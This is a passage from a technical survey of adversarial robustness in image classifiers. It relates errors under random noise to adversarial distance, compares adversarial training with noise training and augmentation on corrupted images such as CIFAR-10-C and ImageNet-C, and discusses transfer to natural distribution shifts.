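The right-hand side reaches one half at ε = −σΦ⁻¹(μ). When μ is below one half, the median distance from a noisy image to the nearest error is therefore at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ), the same expression as in the linear case. At σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, at least half of the noisy images have an error within 0.23, and at least 95% have one within 0.4. These limits hold for any architecture or training method, so a model can exceed them only by making fewer errors in noise.

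The theorem shows that noisy images lie near errors, but it doesn't show that the clean image does. Suppose a model is right on every input within 5.71 of a CIFAR-10 image and wrong on everything farther out. At σ = 0.1, about 1% of noisy copies land beyond 5.71, the same error rate as in the example. The noisy images lie about 0.17 from an error, as the theorem requires, but the clean image is 5.71 from one. We can conclude that the clean image also has an error nearby only if the boundary is close to flat, and the evidence for flatness is the measured fit between distance and noise.

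Ford and colleagues also compared five networks with the theorem's limit by running PGD from 1,000 noisy copies of each test image. All five were close to the limit, so the distance from noisy images to errors could not increase much unless the networks made fewer errors in noise. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training increased this distance mainly by lowering the error rate in noise.

Other theoretical results don't rely on noise. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) proves that if the test inputs themselves come from a distribution with a similar isoperimetric property, any classifier with a constant error rate is vulnerable to small perturbations. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) used samples to estimate how strongly real datasets have this property, and found that it is not the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*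 (2023) shows that a robust classifier can exist only if the data place a large share of their probability on sets of very small volume. Natural images probably meet this condition, since almost every random arrangement of pixels looks like static. So the clean-data theorems don't make adversarial examples inevitable for photographs, and the argument from noise still requires nearly flat boundaries.

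### The exception on handwritten digits

That condition fails on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. Ford and colleagues compared the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which resists small ℓ∞ attacks well, with an ordinary network on several kinds of random change.

| Random change | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.2% | 98.4% |
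| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.3 | 96.9% | 78.2% |
| Pepper noise on 20% of pixels | 81.4% | 27.5% |
| Noise along the 100 main directions of variation in the data | 63.3% | 47.1% |
| Random smooth distortion | 89.5% | 93.2% |

The robust network was worse under every kind of noise and better only under smooth distortion. It appears to have learned to threshold its input, treating each pixel as either black or white. Most MNIST pixels are close to one of these extremes, so a small change to every pixel has no effect after thresholding. Gaussian noise pushes some pixels across the threshold, which turns black into white or white into black. If the threshold is at 0.5, noise with σ = 0.3 flips about 5% of the black pixels. The resulting decision boundary is far from flat, and a network can have such a boundary without any general resistance to noise. Photographs have many intermediate pixel values,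 so thresholding them would destroy much of their content.

### How much random noise it takes to fool a model

One can also start from the adversarial distance and ask how much random noise a model will tolerate. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, had already separated the two kinds of robustness in theory for linear and quadratic classifiers. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, then worked out the ratio for a much broader class. They pick a random direction and move the image along it until the label changes. If the boundary is flat and the direction makes an angle θ with the shortest route to it, the journey is longer than the shortest route by a factor of 1/|cos θ|. In n dimensions the cosine is typically about 1/√n, so

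length of random noise needed ≈ √n × distance to the nearest adversarial example

up to a constant factor that doesn't depend on n. For CIFAR-10 √n is about 55, and for ImageNet it is almost 400. This is the geometry of the half-space formula again, solved for the noise instead of the distance.

The result extends to curved boundaries as long as the curvature is small compared with the inverse of the adversarial distance. Fawzi and colleagues measure curvature by the largest ball that fits against the boundary at its tightest bend. They also prove an intermediate case, in which an attacker searches a random m-dimensional subspace for the smallest change that succeeds. The size of that change is √(n/m) times the adversarial distance. When m is 1% of n, the change is only ten times the adversarial distance and can still be too small to see. In one demonstration, they combined scattered copies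 of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" into a perturbation too faint to notice, and the network changed its label to "pineapple".

The average length was within 10% of the prediction in tests on four networks, with 1,000 images each and m between a quarter and a hundredth of n. The theorem requires flatter boundaries as m gets smaller, so a single random direction is the most demanding case. Fawzi and colleagues examined two-dimensional slices through the boundary and judged the curvature low enough for an m of about n/1000, which is still about 150 directions for an ImageNet photograph. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi later derived similar bounds for Gaussian noise and for noise drawn uniformly from an ℓp ball in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (2018). These bounds accurately predicted the behaviour of deep networks.

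### Why a noise test can miss adversarial examples

A factor of √n means that a model may pass demanding noise tests with an adversarial example right beside every image. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, put a number on the chance of finding it. If a flat boundary passes at distance ε from an image, and the noise comes uniformly from a ball of radius δ ≥ ε, then

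probability that a noisy copy crosses the boundary ≤ ½ (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2)

which shrinks exponentially with n. They trained networks to tell pairs of CIFAR-10 classes apart and attacked each image. In the median pair, the attack succeeded on 90% of test images. They then gave each of the vulnerable images 2,000 random perturbations. When these were up to twice as long as the successful attack, they caused an error on 0.17% of the images. At up to five times the length the figure was 2.6%, and at ten times it was 41%. For a standard ImageNet network, ResNet-50, the attack succeeded on 94% of images, and noise up to ten times as long fooled the network on only 2.5% of those.

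These figures support the general claim but also show the limits of treating decision boundaries as flat. The bound implies that 2,000 perturbations at ten times the attack's length should cause an error on at most about one CIFAR-10 image in 5,000, but Sutton and colleagues found errors on two in five. Either the boundaries bend toward the images, or the attack missed errors closer to the images than those it found.

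Researchers disagree about how much training on noise helps against attacks. Ford and colleagues found a moderate gain, but Sutton and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 even large random perturbations during training did little to reduce vulnerability and greatly reduced accuracy. The half-space formula may explain why the gains are small, since a modest increase in distance requires an enormous reduction in noise errors, far larger than noise training achieves. One CIFAR-10 network that Ford and colleagues trained at σ = 0.15 reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images but 77.5% on noisy test images. In a milder test at σ = 0.1, a noise-trained network still misclassified at least one in 1,000 noisy copies for about 40% of test images.

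### Which vulnerability explains the other

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues take the √n result to mean that greater adversarial robustness provably brings greater robustness to random noise. They report that other researchers take the opposite view, that failures under noise are the underlying problem and adversarial examples follow from them. Ford and colleagues likewise describe adversarial examples as a natural consequence of nonzero error in noise.

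The mathematics can't settle whether one vulnerability causes the other, because for a flat boundary, the distance to it and the error rate at a given σ each determine the other. The training experiments don't show that either comes first. In the photograph models, adversarial training and noise training both increased the distance and improved performance in noise, but adversarial training did more for distance and noise training did more for performance in noise. If one vulnerability simply caused the other, both methods should have moved images along the same line relating distance to performance in noise, but the adversarially trained network departed from that line.

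Ford and colleagues found that several defences other researchers had already discredited also failed to improve robustness to Gaussian noise, so their designers could have caught the problem with an easy noise test. But all of these results concern noise that is equally strong in every direction, unlike fog and contrast loss. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network handled both of those worse than an ordinary network did.

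### The dimension of what a network accepts as a cat

The half-space formula takes the error rate in noise as given and doesn't explain why a network makes errors in so many places. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, look for an explanation in the inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class, such as "cat", as the set of all possible images that the network assigns to that class with a probability above 0.9. Most images in the "cat" manifold look nothing like cats to a person.

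To sample this set, they start from an image of uniform random noise, adjust the pixels by gradient ascent to raise the probability of "cat", and stop once it passes 0.9. They estimate the dimension of the set from many such samples. Their main measure is the participation ratio, where λ₁ to λₙ are the variances of the samples along their principal directions:

participation ratio = (λ₁ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + … + λₙ²)

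If the samples vary equally along k directions and not at all along the others, the ratio is k. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 95% clean accuracy and no robust accuracy, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For natural images of one class, it was about 10. A second estimate, which compares each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours, gave about 20 for natural images and at least 500 for the network. On ImageNet, a standard ResNet-50 reached more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions, compared with about 20 for natural images.

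Volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, so Salvatore and colleagues conclude that the network classifies exponentially more images as cats than people do. A set that extends in almost every direction also passes close to almost every point, including photographs of dogs and aeroplanes. They illustrate this with a toy model, where the set is a randomly positioned ellipsoid with d dimensions. The average squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid falls from about 500 when d is small to about 50 when d is 3,072, the full dimension of the space. But a squared distance of 50 is still a distance of about 7, four times the length of the largest change inside the standard ℓ∞ ball for CIFAR-10. High dimension alone therefore doesn't bring the toy set as close to images as real adversarial examples are.

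If the account is right, more robust networks should have class sets of lower dimension that lie farther from other images. Salvatore and colleagues tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0% to above 70%, nearly all from the RobustBench leaderboard's ℓ∞ section. Dimension fell as robust accuracy rose, although nobody had trained the networks to reduce it. The squared distance from random noise to the class set was close to zero for the highest-dimensional sets and about 600 for the lowest-dimensional ones. Distances from natural images were slightly shorter but followed the same pattern, and the ImageNet results were consistent with these.

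Even the most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250, far above the ratio of 10 for natural images. In a network with 43% robust accuracy, the ratio ranged from about 1,400 to 3,000 depending on the class, and all the samples looked like noise. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, the samples for deer, dog and horse were recognisable, and the ratios for those classes were 80, 133 and 140.

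Two features of the method weaken the evidence that dimension affects robustness. First, the search starts from uniform noise, which varies equally in all 3,072 dimensions. If a network becomes confident after only a small change to the image, the samples stay near their starting points and keep that high dimension. The participation ratio then partly reflects how far the samples moved. Second, robust networks typically assign 60% to 70% probability to images they classify correctly, while ordinary ones often assign 95% or more. A fixed threshold of 0.9 therefore selects a more extreme set of images in a robust network, which could by itself lower the measured dimension. Reducing the dimension directly and then measuring robust accuracy would give stronger evidence than a correlation across existing models.

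In an earlier study by an overlapping team, *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) found the opposite trend. They cut through the space of images with random flat slices and recorded how many dimensions a slice needed to reliably meet a class region. They too found class regions of more than 3,000 dimensions on CIFAR-10, but networks that were more accurate and more robust to corruption had regions of higher dimension. The two studies don't strictly contradict each other, because they measure dimension differently and compare it with different kinds of robustness. But if both trends hold up, low dimension cannot be a sign of robustness in general.

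### Whether the two accounts compete

Salvatore and colleagues present their account as an alternative to explanations based on nonzero test error, including that of Ford and colleagues. They also object that if networks were close to linear, a one-step attack should do as well as PGD, which it doesn't. This is weaker evidence against the half-space formula than it seems, because a boundary can be flat enough for the formula to predict distances well and still bend enough for repeated gradient steps to find errors that one step misses.

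The two accounts are geometrically compatible. In the linear model, the error set is a half-space, which extends in all n dimensions. A class region that extends in nearly every direction will also contain some noisy copies of any photograph. Salvatore and colleagues offer a reason why errors occur under noise, and Ford and colleagues explain how close the nearest error must be, given the error rate under noise.

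In Ford and colleagues' view, a model that made almost no errors in heavy noise would also be hard to attack, as long as its boundaries stayed nearly flat. Salvatore and colleagues hold instead that robustness requires class regions with about as few dimensions as those of human vision. Noise-trained networks could help separate the two views. If such a network's adversarial distance grew while its class regions kept nearly all their dimensions, dimension would not be the deciding factor. If adversarial distance grew only where the dimension fell, errors in noise would look more like a symptom of high dimension.

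## Whether training against attacks helps with common corruptions

Adversarial training can raise average accuracy on corrupted images by several percentage points, but it lowers accuracy on foggy and low-contrast images. The gain depends on the attack radius used in training and is small for larger photographs. Varied data augmentation has produced better results, and some of the most robust recent models were never trained on attacks.

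### Higher average accuracy, but worse results in fog

Ford and colleagues tested three networks on CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 version of ImageNet-C. The first had ordinary training, the second was the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, and the third was trained on images with added Gaussian noise of random strength up to σ = 0.1. The scores exclude the Gaussian noise corruption and average over the five severities.

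| Corruption | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Gaussian-noise training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 59.3% | 82.8% | 91.8% |
| Impulse noise | 53.3% | 68.8% | 81.5% |
| Glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| Gaussian blur | 75.3% | 82.1% | 74.2% |
| Motion blur | 81.2% | 80.5% | 71.6% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
| Contrast loss | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% |
| Average of all corruptions tested | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% |

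Adversarial training and noise training both raised the average by almost five points. Noise training helped more with noise. Adversarial training did better than noise training on all five kinds of blur, but it beat ordinary training on only three.

But adversarial training lowered accuracy under fog and contrast loss, and the drop grew with severity. At the mildest level, the adversarially trained network trailed the ordinary one by about eight points on both, roughly the same gap as on clean images. At the most severe level, its accuracy was 55.3% under contrast loss, against 85.7% for the ordinary network, and 44.2% in fog, against 76.6%. The noise-trained network did even worse at that level, with 19.4% under contrast loss and 38.0% in fog.

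Other researchers found no average gain. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that ℓ∞ adversarial training can strongly reduce accuracy on ImageNet-C, with fog and contrast again among the worst cases. Adversarially trained networks also did worse on corrupted handwritten digits. These results raise the questions of why fog and contrast behave differently from noise and why the average gain appears in only some experiments.

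### How the Fourier test works

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, tried to answer the first question by examining the spatial frequencies of the corruptions. A Fourier transform represents an image as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves vary slowly across the image and carry its broad areas of light and dark. High-frequency waves alternate every few pixels and carry fine texture. Their test measures how sensitive a network is to each wave separately.

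1. Make a pattern U that contains a single wave and has ℓ2 length 1.
2. Multiply it by a fixed size v and a random sign r, and add it to each colour channel of a test image, which gives x + r·v·U.
3. Record the network's error rate over many test images.
4. Repeat this for every frequency and plot the error rates on a grid, with the lowest frequencies in the centre.

With v = 4 on CIFAR-10, the ordinary network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained and noise-trained networks made far fewer errors than it did at high frequencies but more at the very lowest. Filtered noise gave the same result. The ordinary network had less than half the error rate of the other two on noise limited to a narrow band of the lowest frequencies, but it did much worse than them on noise containing only high frequencies.

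To compare this with the benchmark, Yin and colleagues calculated how much of each corruption lies in the high frequencies. If H is a filter that keeps only those frequencies, then for a corruption c

high-frequency share = ‖H(c(x) − x)‖² / ‖c(x) − x‖²

averaged over images and severities. Noise has a high share. So do many kinds of blur, because they remove fine detail. Fog and contrast loss have a low share, since they mostly change broad areas of light and dark. The higher the share, the more adversarial training and noise training tended to improve on ordinary training. Where the share was low, both tended to do harm.

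### Why attacks in a norm ball push a network toward low frequencies

Natural images have most of their energy in the low frequencies, but an ℓ2 ball allows perturbations of the same size at any frequency. A perturbation that is negligible beside an image's strong low-frequency content can overwhelm its faint high-frequency content. Ordinary networks make heavy use of that faint content. Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet networks on high frequencies alone, and the networks reached over 50% accuracy on images whose remaining detail was nearly invisible to people. Attacks during training make this detail unreliable, so the network learns to ignore it and relies more on broad light and dark areas, which fog and contrast loss alter.

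PGD perturbations against the ordinary network had a larger share of their energy at high frequencies than natural images do. Adversarial training shifted the perturbations' energy to low frequencies, and their spectrum then resembled that of natural images.

A simple filter reproduced much of adversarial training's effect on corruptions. Yin and colleagues trained a network behind a filter that removed high frequencies from every input, and it averaged 83.0% on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 81.0% for the adversarially trained network and 77.3% for an ordinary one. Like adversarial training, the filter reduced accuracy in fog (from the ordinary network's 90.0% to 81.9%) and under contrast loss (from 82.3% to 69.2%). Adversarial training did better on noise, but much of its benefit on the other corruptions may come from discarding fine detail. Filtering does not defend against attacks, because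 ordinary networks also have errors at lower frequencies, where an attacker can find them.

The frequency account is weaker for low-frequency corruptions. If sensitivity to frequencies were the whole explanation, training on low-frequency noise should help in fog. To test this, Yin and colleagues trained a network on noise with the same average spectrum as fog. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy in the most severe fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that networks can easily learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, because low frequencies carry most of the image content. Fog also differs from noise with the same spectrum in how its waves line up, which can't be seen from the spectrum.

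The sensitivity maps may also differ for other models. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, measured frequency sensitivity from the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The frequencies to which models were most sensitive depended on the dataset and architecture as well as the training method.

### The best radius for corruptions is smaller than the usual one

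Much of the disagreement about average gains comes from the attack radius used in training. Earlier researchers had mostly tested published robust models on corrupted images, and those models were trained at the radii that attack benchmarks use. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, instead trained the same small network, a ResNet-18, at many radii. Its average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 74.6% with ordinary training, 73.8% with ℓ∞ training at the usual radius of 8/255, and 82.7% with ℓ∞ training at 1/255.

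The pattern was the same for ℓ2 attacks, where 0.5 is a common radius. The figures again average over five severities.

| Corruption | Ordinary training | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 47.1% | 83.4% | 83.8% | 78.4% |
| Glass blur | 56.6% | 77.2% | 81.5% | 76.7% |
| Frost | 80.6% | 86.9% | 79.7% | 71.5% |
| Brightness | 93.3% | 92.0% | 85.4% | 79.0% |
| Fog | 88.5% | 77.5% | 61.5% | 54.1% |
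| Contrast loss | 76.4% | 63.5% | 50.5% | 44.0% |
| Average of all 15 | 74.6% | 83.4% | 79.4% | 73.7% |

Kireev and colleagues attribute the peak at a small radius to the loss of clean accuracy that comes with adversarial training. At ε = 0.1 the network still classified 93.6% of clean images correctly, against 95.1% with ordinary training. Larger radii lower clean accuracy further, and accuracy on corrupted images falls with it. The model that best resists attacks is therefore not the best on corrupted images, and choosing a model by its robust accuracy at the standard radius may bring no gain on them.

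No radius suits every corruption. Among the radii tested, performance was best at about 0.05 for frost and at 0.5 for impulse noise. Performance on fog and contrast loss fell at every radius, and even at ε = 0.01 it fell by 1.8 points on fog and 4.1 on contrast loss. Tuning the radius therefore improves the trade-off between high and low frequencies but doesn't remove it.

AdvProp, a variant of adversarial training, trains on both clean and attacked images and keeps separate normalisation layers for the two. In the same experiments, it scored 88.2% in fog, almost the same as ordinary training, and averaged 82.9% overall. It still lost about eight points when image contrast was reduced.

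The radius doesn't explain every difference between the studies. At 8/255, the adversarially trained network in Ford and colleagues' tests was almost five points better than an ordinary one, while the ResNet-18 was about one point worse. Kireev and colleagues attribute the difference to architecture and training settings. The gain also depends on the kind of image. On ImageNet-100, which contains every tenth ImageNet class at full resolution, the best ℓ2 radius raised average accuracy on corrupted images only from 47.5% to 48.4%, and the best ℓ∞ radius only to 47.7%.

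### Why tiny attacks help against large corruptions

A radius of 0.1 is far smaller than the changes in the benchmark. At medium severity, the corruptions move a CIFAR-10 image by an average ℓ2 distance of between 1.6 (defocus blur) and 11.4 (frost), so the worst-case bound for small shifts cannot explain the improvement. Kireev and colleagues suggest that the link between adversarial distance and errors on noisy images may extend to other large random changes.

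That explanation fits noise best, and noise accounts for about two thirds of the total improvement on CIFAR-10-C, though only three of the benchmark's 15 corruptions are noise. Training with ℓ2 attacks at ε = 0.1 raised average accuracy from 53% to 82% on those three and from about 80% to 84% on the other 12.

Distance in pixel values is a poor predictor of how many errors a corruption causes. At the highest severity, fog moves an image by about 10 and brightness by about 13, yet fog causes many more errors. Kireev and colleagues found that LPIPS, a perceptual distance that compares the internal activations a trained network produces for two images, tracked error rates better than pixel distance for every group of corruptions except noise. They then trained networks against perturbations of the internal activations as well as the pixels. This slightly raised average accuracy on corrupted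 images, from 83.4% to 84.1% on CIFAR-10-C and from 48.4% to 48.8% on ImageNet-100.

### How it compares with other kinds of training

Training with random noise is the obvious alternative, but the results depend heavily on how the noise is added. When Kireev and colleagues added noise of a fixed strength to every training image, the network specialised in that strength and did worse on both weaker and stronger noise. It averaged 80.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. When they left half of each batch clean and made the noise stronger, the average rose to 85.0%, higher than any of their ResNet-18 networks trained only on attacks. This comparison favours noise training because CIFAR-10-C includes the type of noise used in training. Without the three noise corruptions, noise training and ℓ2 adversarial training both average about 84%.

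Varied augmentation did better than either. AutoAugment is a learned mixture of image edits that its designers tuned for accuracy on clean images. Yin and colleagues removed the brightness and contrast edits, because CIFAR-10-C tests those, and the network still scored 86.1% on the benchmark. It scored about 95% on both fog and reduced contrast, so a network can be robust to both noise and fog.

AugMix blends several randomly edited versions of each image, and its full form also penalises the network if its predictions differ between versions. In Kireev and colleagues' experiments, the full form reached 88.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C and 59.3% on the corrupted ImageNet-100. Adding adversarial perturbations of the internal activations raised these to 89.6% and 61.1%, so adversarial training can still add a point or two to a stronger method. On ImageNet-100, augmentation alone gained almost 12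 points over ordinary training, while adversarial training alone gained about one.

### Four measurement traps

The public version of ImageNet-C consists of JPEG files, and compression adds a second corruption to the intended one. Ford and colleagues tested a noise-trained ImageNet network on the most severe Gaussian noise. Its accuracy was 57% when they applied the noise in memory and 10% on the released files, although a person can hardly tell the two sets of images apart. Compression can also reverse the measured effect of noise training. In the mildest fog, noise training lowered accuracy from 67.3% to 65.1% in memory, but on the released files it seemed to raise it from 61.3% to 62.9%. CIFAR-10-C avoids this problem because its files store uncompressed pixel values.

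Average accuracy and mean corruption error can also give opposite results. Yin and colleagues found that adversarial training raised average accuracy from 77% to 81% but worsened the mean corruption error from 100 to 108, using the ordinary network as the baseline instead of AlexNet. Because the score divides by the baseline's errors, it gives heavy weight to losses on corruptions where the baseline rarely fails. The error on brightness rose from 5% to 13%, a ratio of 2.6, while the error on impulse noise fell from 46% to 31%, a ratio of 0.7. Without fog and brightness, the mean corruption error would have been 84, well below the ordinary network's 100.

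The apparent effect of adversarial training also depends on the baseline. Adversarially trained networks scored 77.0% on contrast loss in both of the 2019 studies. The ordinary network scored 92.2% in one study and 82.3% in the other, so adversarial training appeared to lower the score by about 15 points in the first and about five in the second.

Tuning a method on the test corruptions carries a similar risk to training on them. Kireev and colleagues had chosen their radii this way, so they repeated the selection with four other corruptions. The selected radius changed in only one case, where the final accuracy stayed the same.

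### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent adversarial training on CIFAR-10 still gives modest results on corrupted images. *Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) trains separate copies of a network on clean images, ℓ∞ attacks and ℓ2 attacks, and regularly merges their weights. Its ResNet-18 reached 77.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 75.2% for plain adversarial training. Removing the ℓ2 copy lowered accuracy to 77.7%, while removing the clean copy lowered it to 76.4%, which fits the earlier finding that preserving clean accuracy helps on corrupted images. Some methods that train one network against several norms at once scored below 55%.

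These figures are hard to compare with ordinary training because the comparison includes no ordinarily trained network. Wang and colleagues describe the scores as accuracy at the highest severity, but the 75.2% for plain adversarial training is close to the 73.8% that Kireev and colleagues measured at 8/255 as an average over all severities. The ordinary ResNet-18 from 2021 scored 57.9% at the highest severity and 74.6% over all severities. If the new scores are also averages over all severities, plain adversarial training gained almost nothing.

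Large pretrained models have done well without attacks in training. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* compares 36 vision models on six kinds of altered image, including ImageNet-C. The best model, DINOv2-G, misclassified an average of 10.3% of the images it had classified correctly before they were altered. Its developers trained it on a large, curated collection of unlabeled images, without adversarial training. Across the 36 models, this failure rate was about 13 percentage points lower for each tenfold increase in model size and about three points lower for each tenfold increase in training data. Larger models also tended to have more data, so the figures don't fully separate the two effects.

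Adversarial training now reduces clean accuracy less than it used to in models that answer questions about images. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) replaced the vision component of such a model with one adversarially trained on web-scale images and captions. Average question-answering accuracy on clean images fell only from 54.5% to 51.9%, while accuracy under the strongest attack rose from zero to 25.9%. If lost clean accuracy is what limits adversarial training on corrupted images, these components might handle corruptions better than earlier robust models. These accuracy figures cover only clean and attacked images, so they don't settle the question. Malik and colleagues also found that adding random noise to clean images left the original, non-robust model's performance largely intact, although it failed almost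 completely under attack.

Current vision-language models generally have more trouble with resampling and geometric distortion, such as enlarging an image or warping it elastically, than with noise. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested 11 open models on 133 corrupted settings, and these changes caused the largest losses, up to 34 points. The models often coped well with heavy noise and compression. On a test of visual understanding, mild glass blur lowered scores by an average of 8.1 points, whereas a severe reduction in brightness lowered them by only 1.6. Turning the image upside down lowered scores more than 39 of the 42 graded corruptions did at their highest severity.

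Saxena and colleagues did not test adversarial training, and there are reasons to doubt that the usual kind would help much. Its largest gains on CIFAR-10 were on noise, which these models often handle well already. Warping an image can change many pixel values by a large amount while leaving its content recognisable, and a small norm ball doesn't include changes that large. On CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 pixels wide, ℓ2 adversarial training raised accuracy from 77% to 90% on pixelated images but only from 84% to 87% on elastic distortion.

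## Whether adversarial robustness carries over to natural distribution shifts

On photographs with unfamiliar viewpoints, backgrounds or sources, adversarially trained image models generally do no better than ordinary models with the same clean accuracy, and often do worse than the ordinary version of the same network. They do have an advantage on drawings and sketches, and on similar frames of a video. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, still presents adversarial training as a way to improve out-of-distribution performance in general, on the grounds that it makes decision boundaries smoother and less sensitive to shifts in the input.

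### Effective and relative robustness

A model can lose less accuracy on shifted data simply because it is less accurate on clean data. Suppose ordinary models that score 80% on clean images score 60% on a shifted test set, and ordinary models that score 60% on clean images score 45%. Adversarial training turns one of the 80% models into a model that scores 60% on clean images and 45% on shifted ones. The new model loses 15 points instead of 20, but so do ordinary models with the same clean accuracy, so the smaller loss doesn't show that adversarial training made the model more robust to the shift.

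Effective robustness, ρ, corrects for the starting point by subtracting β, the shifted accuracy that a model's clean accuracy predicts. In the example β(60%) is 45%, so ρ is zero. To estimate β from real models, Taori and colleagues convert accuracies to log-odds and fit a straight line through the ordinary models only:

log( β(x) / (1 − β(x)) ) = a · log( x / (1 − x) ) + b

A method can raise ρ and still leave the model worse on both test sets. They therefore also measure relative robustness, τ, which compares a modified model f′ with the original f:

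τ(f′) = shifted accuracy of f′ − shifted accuracy of f

In the example, τ is −15 points. If the adversarially trained model had scored 50% on the shifted data, ρ would be +5 and τ would be −10. It would then do better on the shifted data than its clean accuracy predicts, but still worse than the original model. A useful method needs both ρ and τ to be positive.

### What 204 ImageNet models showed

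Taori and colleagues ran 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. The models include 78 with standard training, 86 whose developers had tried to make them robust, through adversarial training among other methods, and 30 trained on far more data than the ImageNet training set. Besides corruptions, stylised images and PGD attacks, the conditions cover seven natural shifts:

- ImageNetV2, the close copy of the original test set
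- ObjectNet, photographs of objects with varied backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints
- individual frames from two video collections, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust, which count as two shifts
- the same two collections again, with each model scored on its worst frame among 20 neighbours
- ImageNet-A, the web photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong

Clean accuracy predicted most of the results. Among standard models, a line relating accuracy under shift to clean accuracy fitted almost perfectly on ImageNetV2 (r² = 1.00) and nearly as well on ObjectNet (r² = 0.95). On the first four shifts, adversarially trained models and most other models with a robustness method stayed close to the line for standard models, apart from a few on YTBB-Robust.

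On the worst-frame tests, by contrast, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 on YTBB-Robust. This makes sense because neighbouring frames look almost the same to a person, and scoring a model on the worst one resembles an attack. But the models had also lost clean accuracy. Among ResNet-50 networks, average relative robustness was −8.5 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and −0.7 on YTBB-Robust, so the ordinary networks were still more accurate on the worst frames.

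Adversarial training had its best result on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, toys and other renditions that Taori and colleagues analysed separately. One network trained with PGD attacks and a built-in denoising step passed both tests, with an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7.

They also asked whether a model's performance under attack predicts its effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The correlation was −0.05 for PGD attacks and 0.24 for average accuracy on corruptions. These values are low partly because effective robustness on ImageNetV2 varied by only about three points across the models. However, the other natural shifts led to similar conclusions, and no single synthetic test was a consistent predictor. Performance under ℓp attacks correlated best with the worst-frame tests, while performance on brightness changes and Gaussian blur correlated better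 with shifts between datasets. But models trained on brightness changes or blur had no substantial effective robustness on the shifts between datasets.

Training on larger and more diverse data was the main exception, and the only method that helped on several natural shifts. The gains on ImageNetV2 were small. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes gained 2.1 points of effective robustness, and models trained on a billion Instagram images gained 1.5. A large dataset alone did not guarantee a gain. One network trained on 300 million images from a Google collection gained 1.1 points, but another trained on the same collection scored −0.23. On ImageNet-R, the best model with extra data reached 29.1 points.

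### The same architecture trained in different ways

The 204 models differ in many respects besides training method. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) compares 55 ImageNet models, including several architectures tested with ordinary training, adversarial training at 4/255 and pretraining on a larger dataset. The table gives the results for ConvNeXt-L, a large convolutional network. It also includes a ResNet-152 with ordinary training, because its clean accuracy almost equals that of the adversarially trained ConvNeXt-L.

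| Model and training | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L, ordinary | 84.3% | 74.2% | 27.1% | 41.3% | 53.5% | 40.1% |
| ConvNeXt-L, pretrained on 14 million images | 86.6% | 77.1% | 30.6% | 59.8% | 64.2% | 49.9% |
| ConvNeXt-L, adversarial | 78.1% | 66.2% | 17.7% | 14.1% | 59.4% | 45.1% |
| ResNet-152, ordinary | 78.2% | 66.9% | 20.0% | 6.4% | 40.5% | 27.9% |

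Adversarial training lowered ConvNeXt-L's accuracy by 8 points on ImageNetV2, 9 on ObjectNet and 27 on ImageNet-A, and raised it by 5 to 6 points on renditions and sketches. Comparing the adversarially trained model with the ResNet-152 gives a rough idea of how much of the loss comes from lower clean accuracy. The two score about the same on ImageNetV2, and the adversarially trained model is slightly behind on ObjectNet, so lower clean accuracy accounts for most of the loss on those sets. The adversarially trained model leads by 17 to 19 points on renditions and sketches. It also leads on ImageNet-A, but that comparison is unfair to the ResNet-152 because the dataset's collectors selected images that a closely related network misclassified.

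Pretraining on more images raised accuracy on every set in the table. On renditions and sketches it helped more than adversarial training did.

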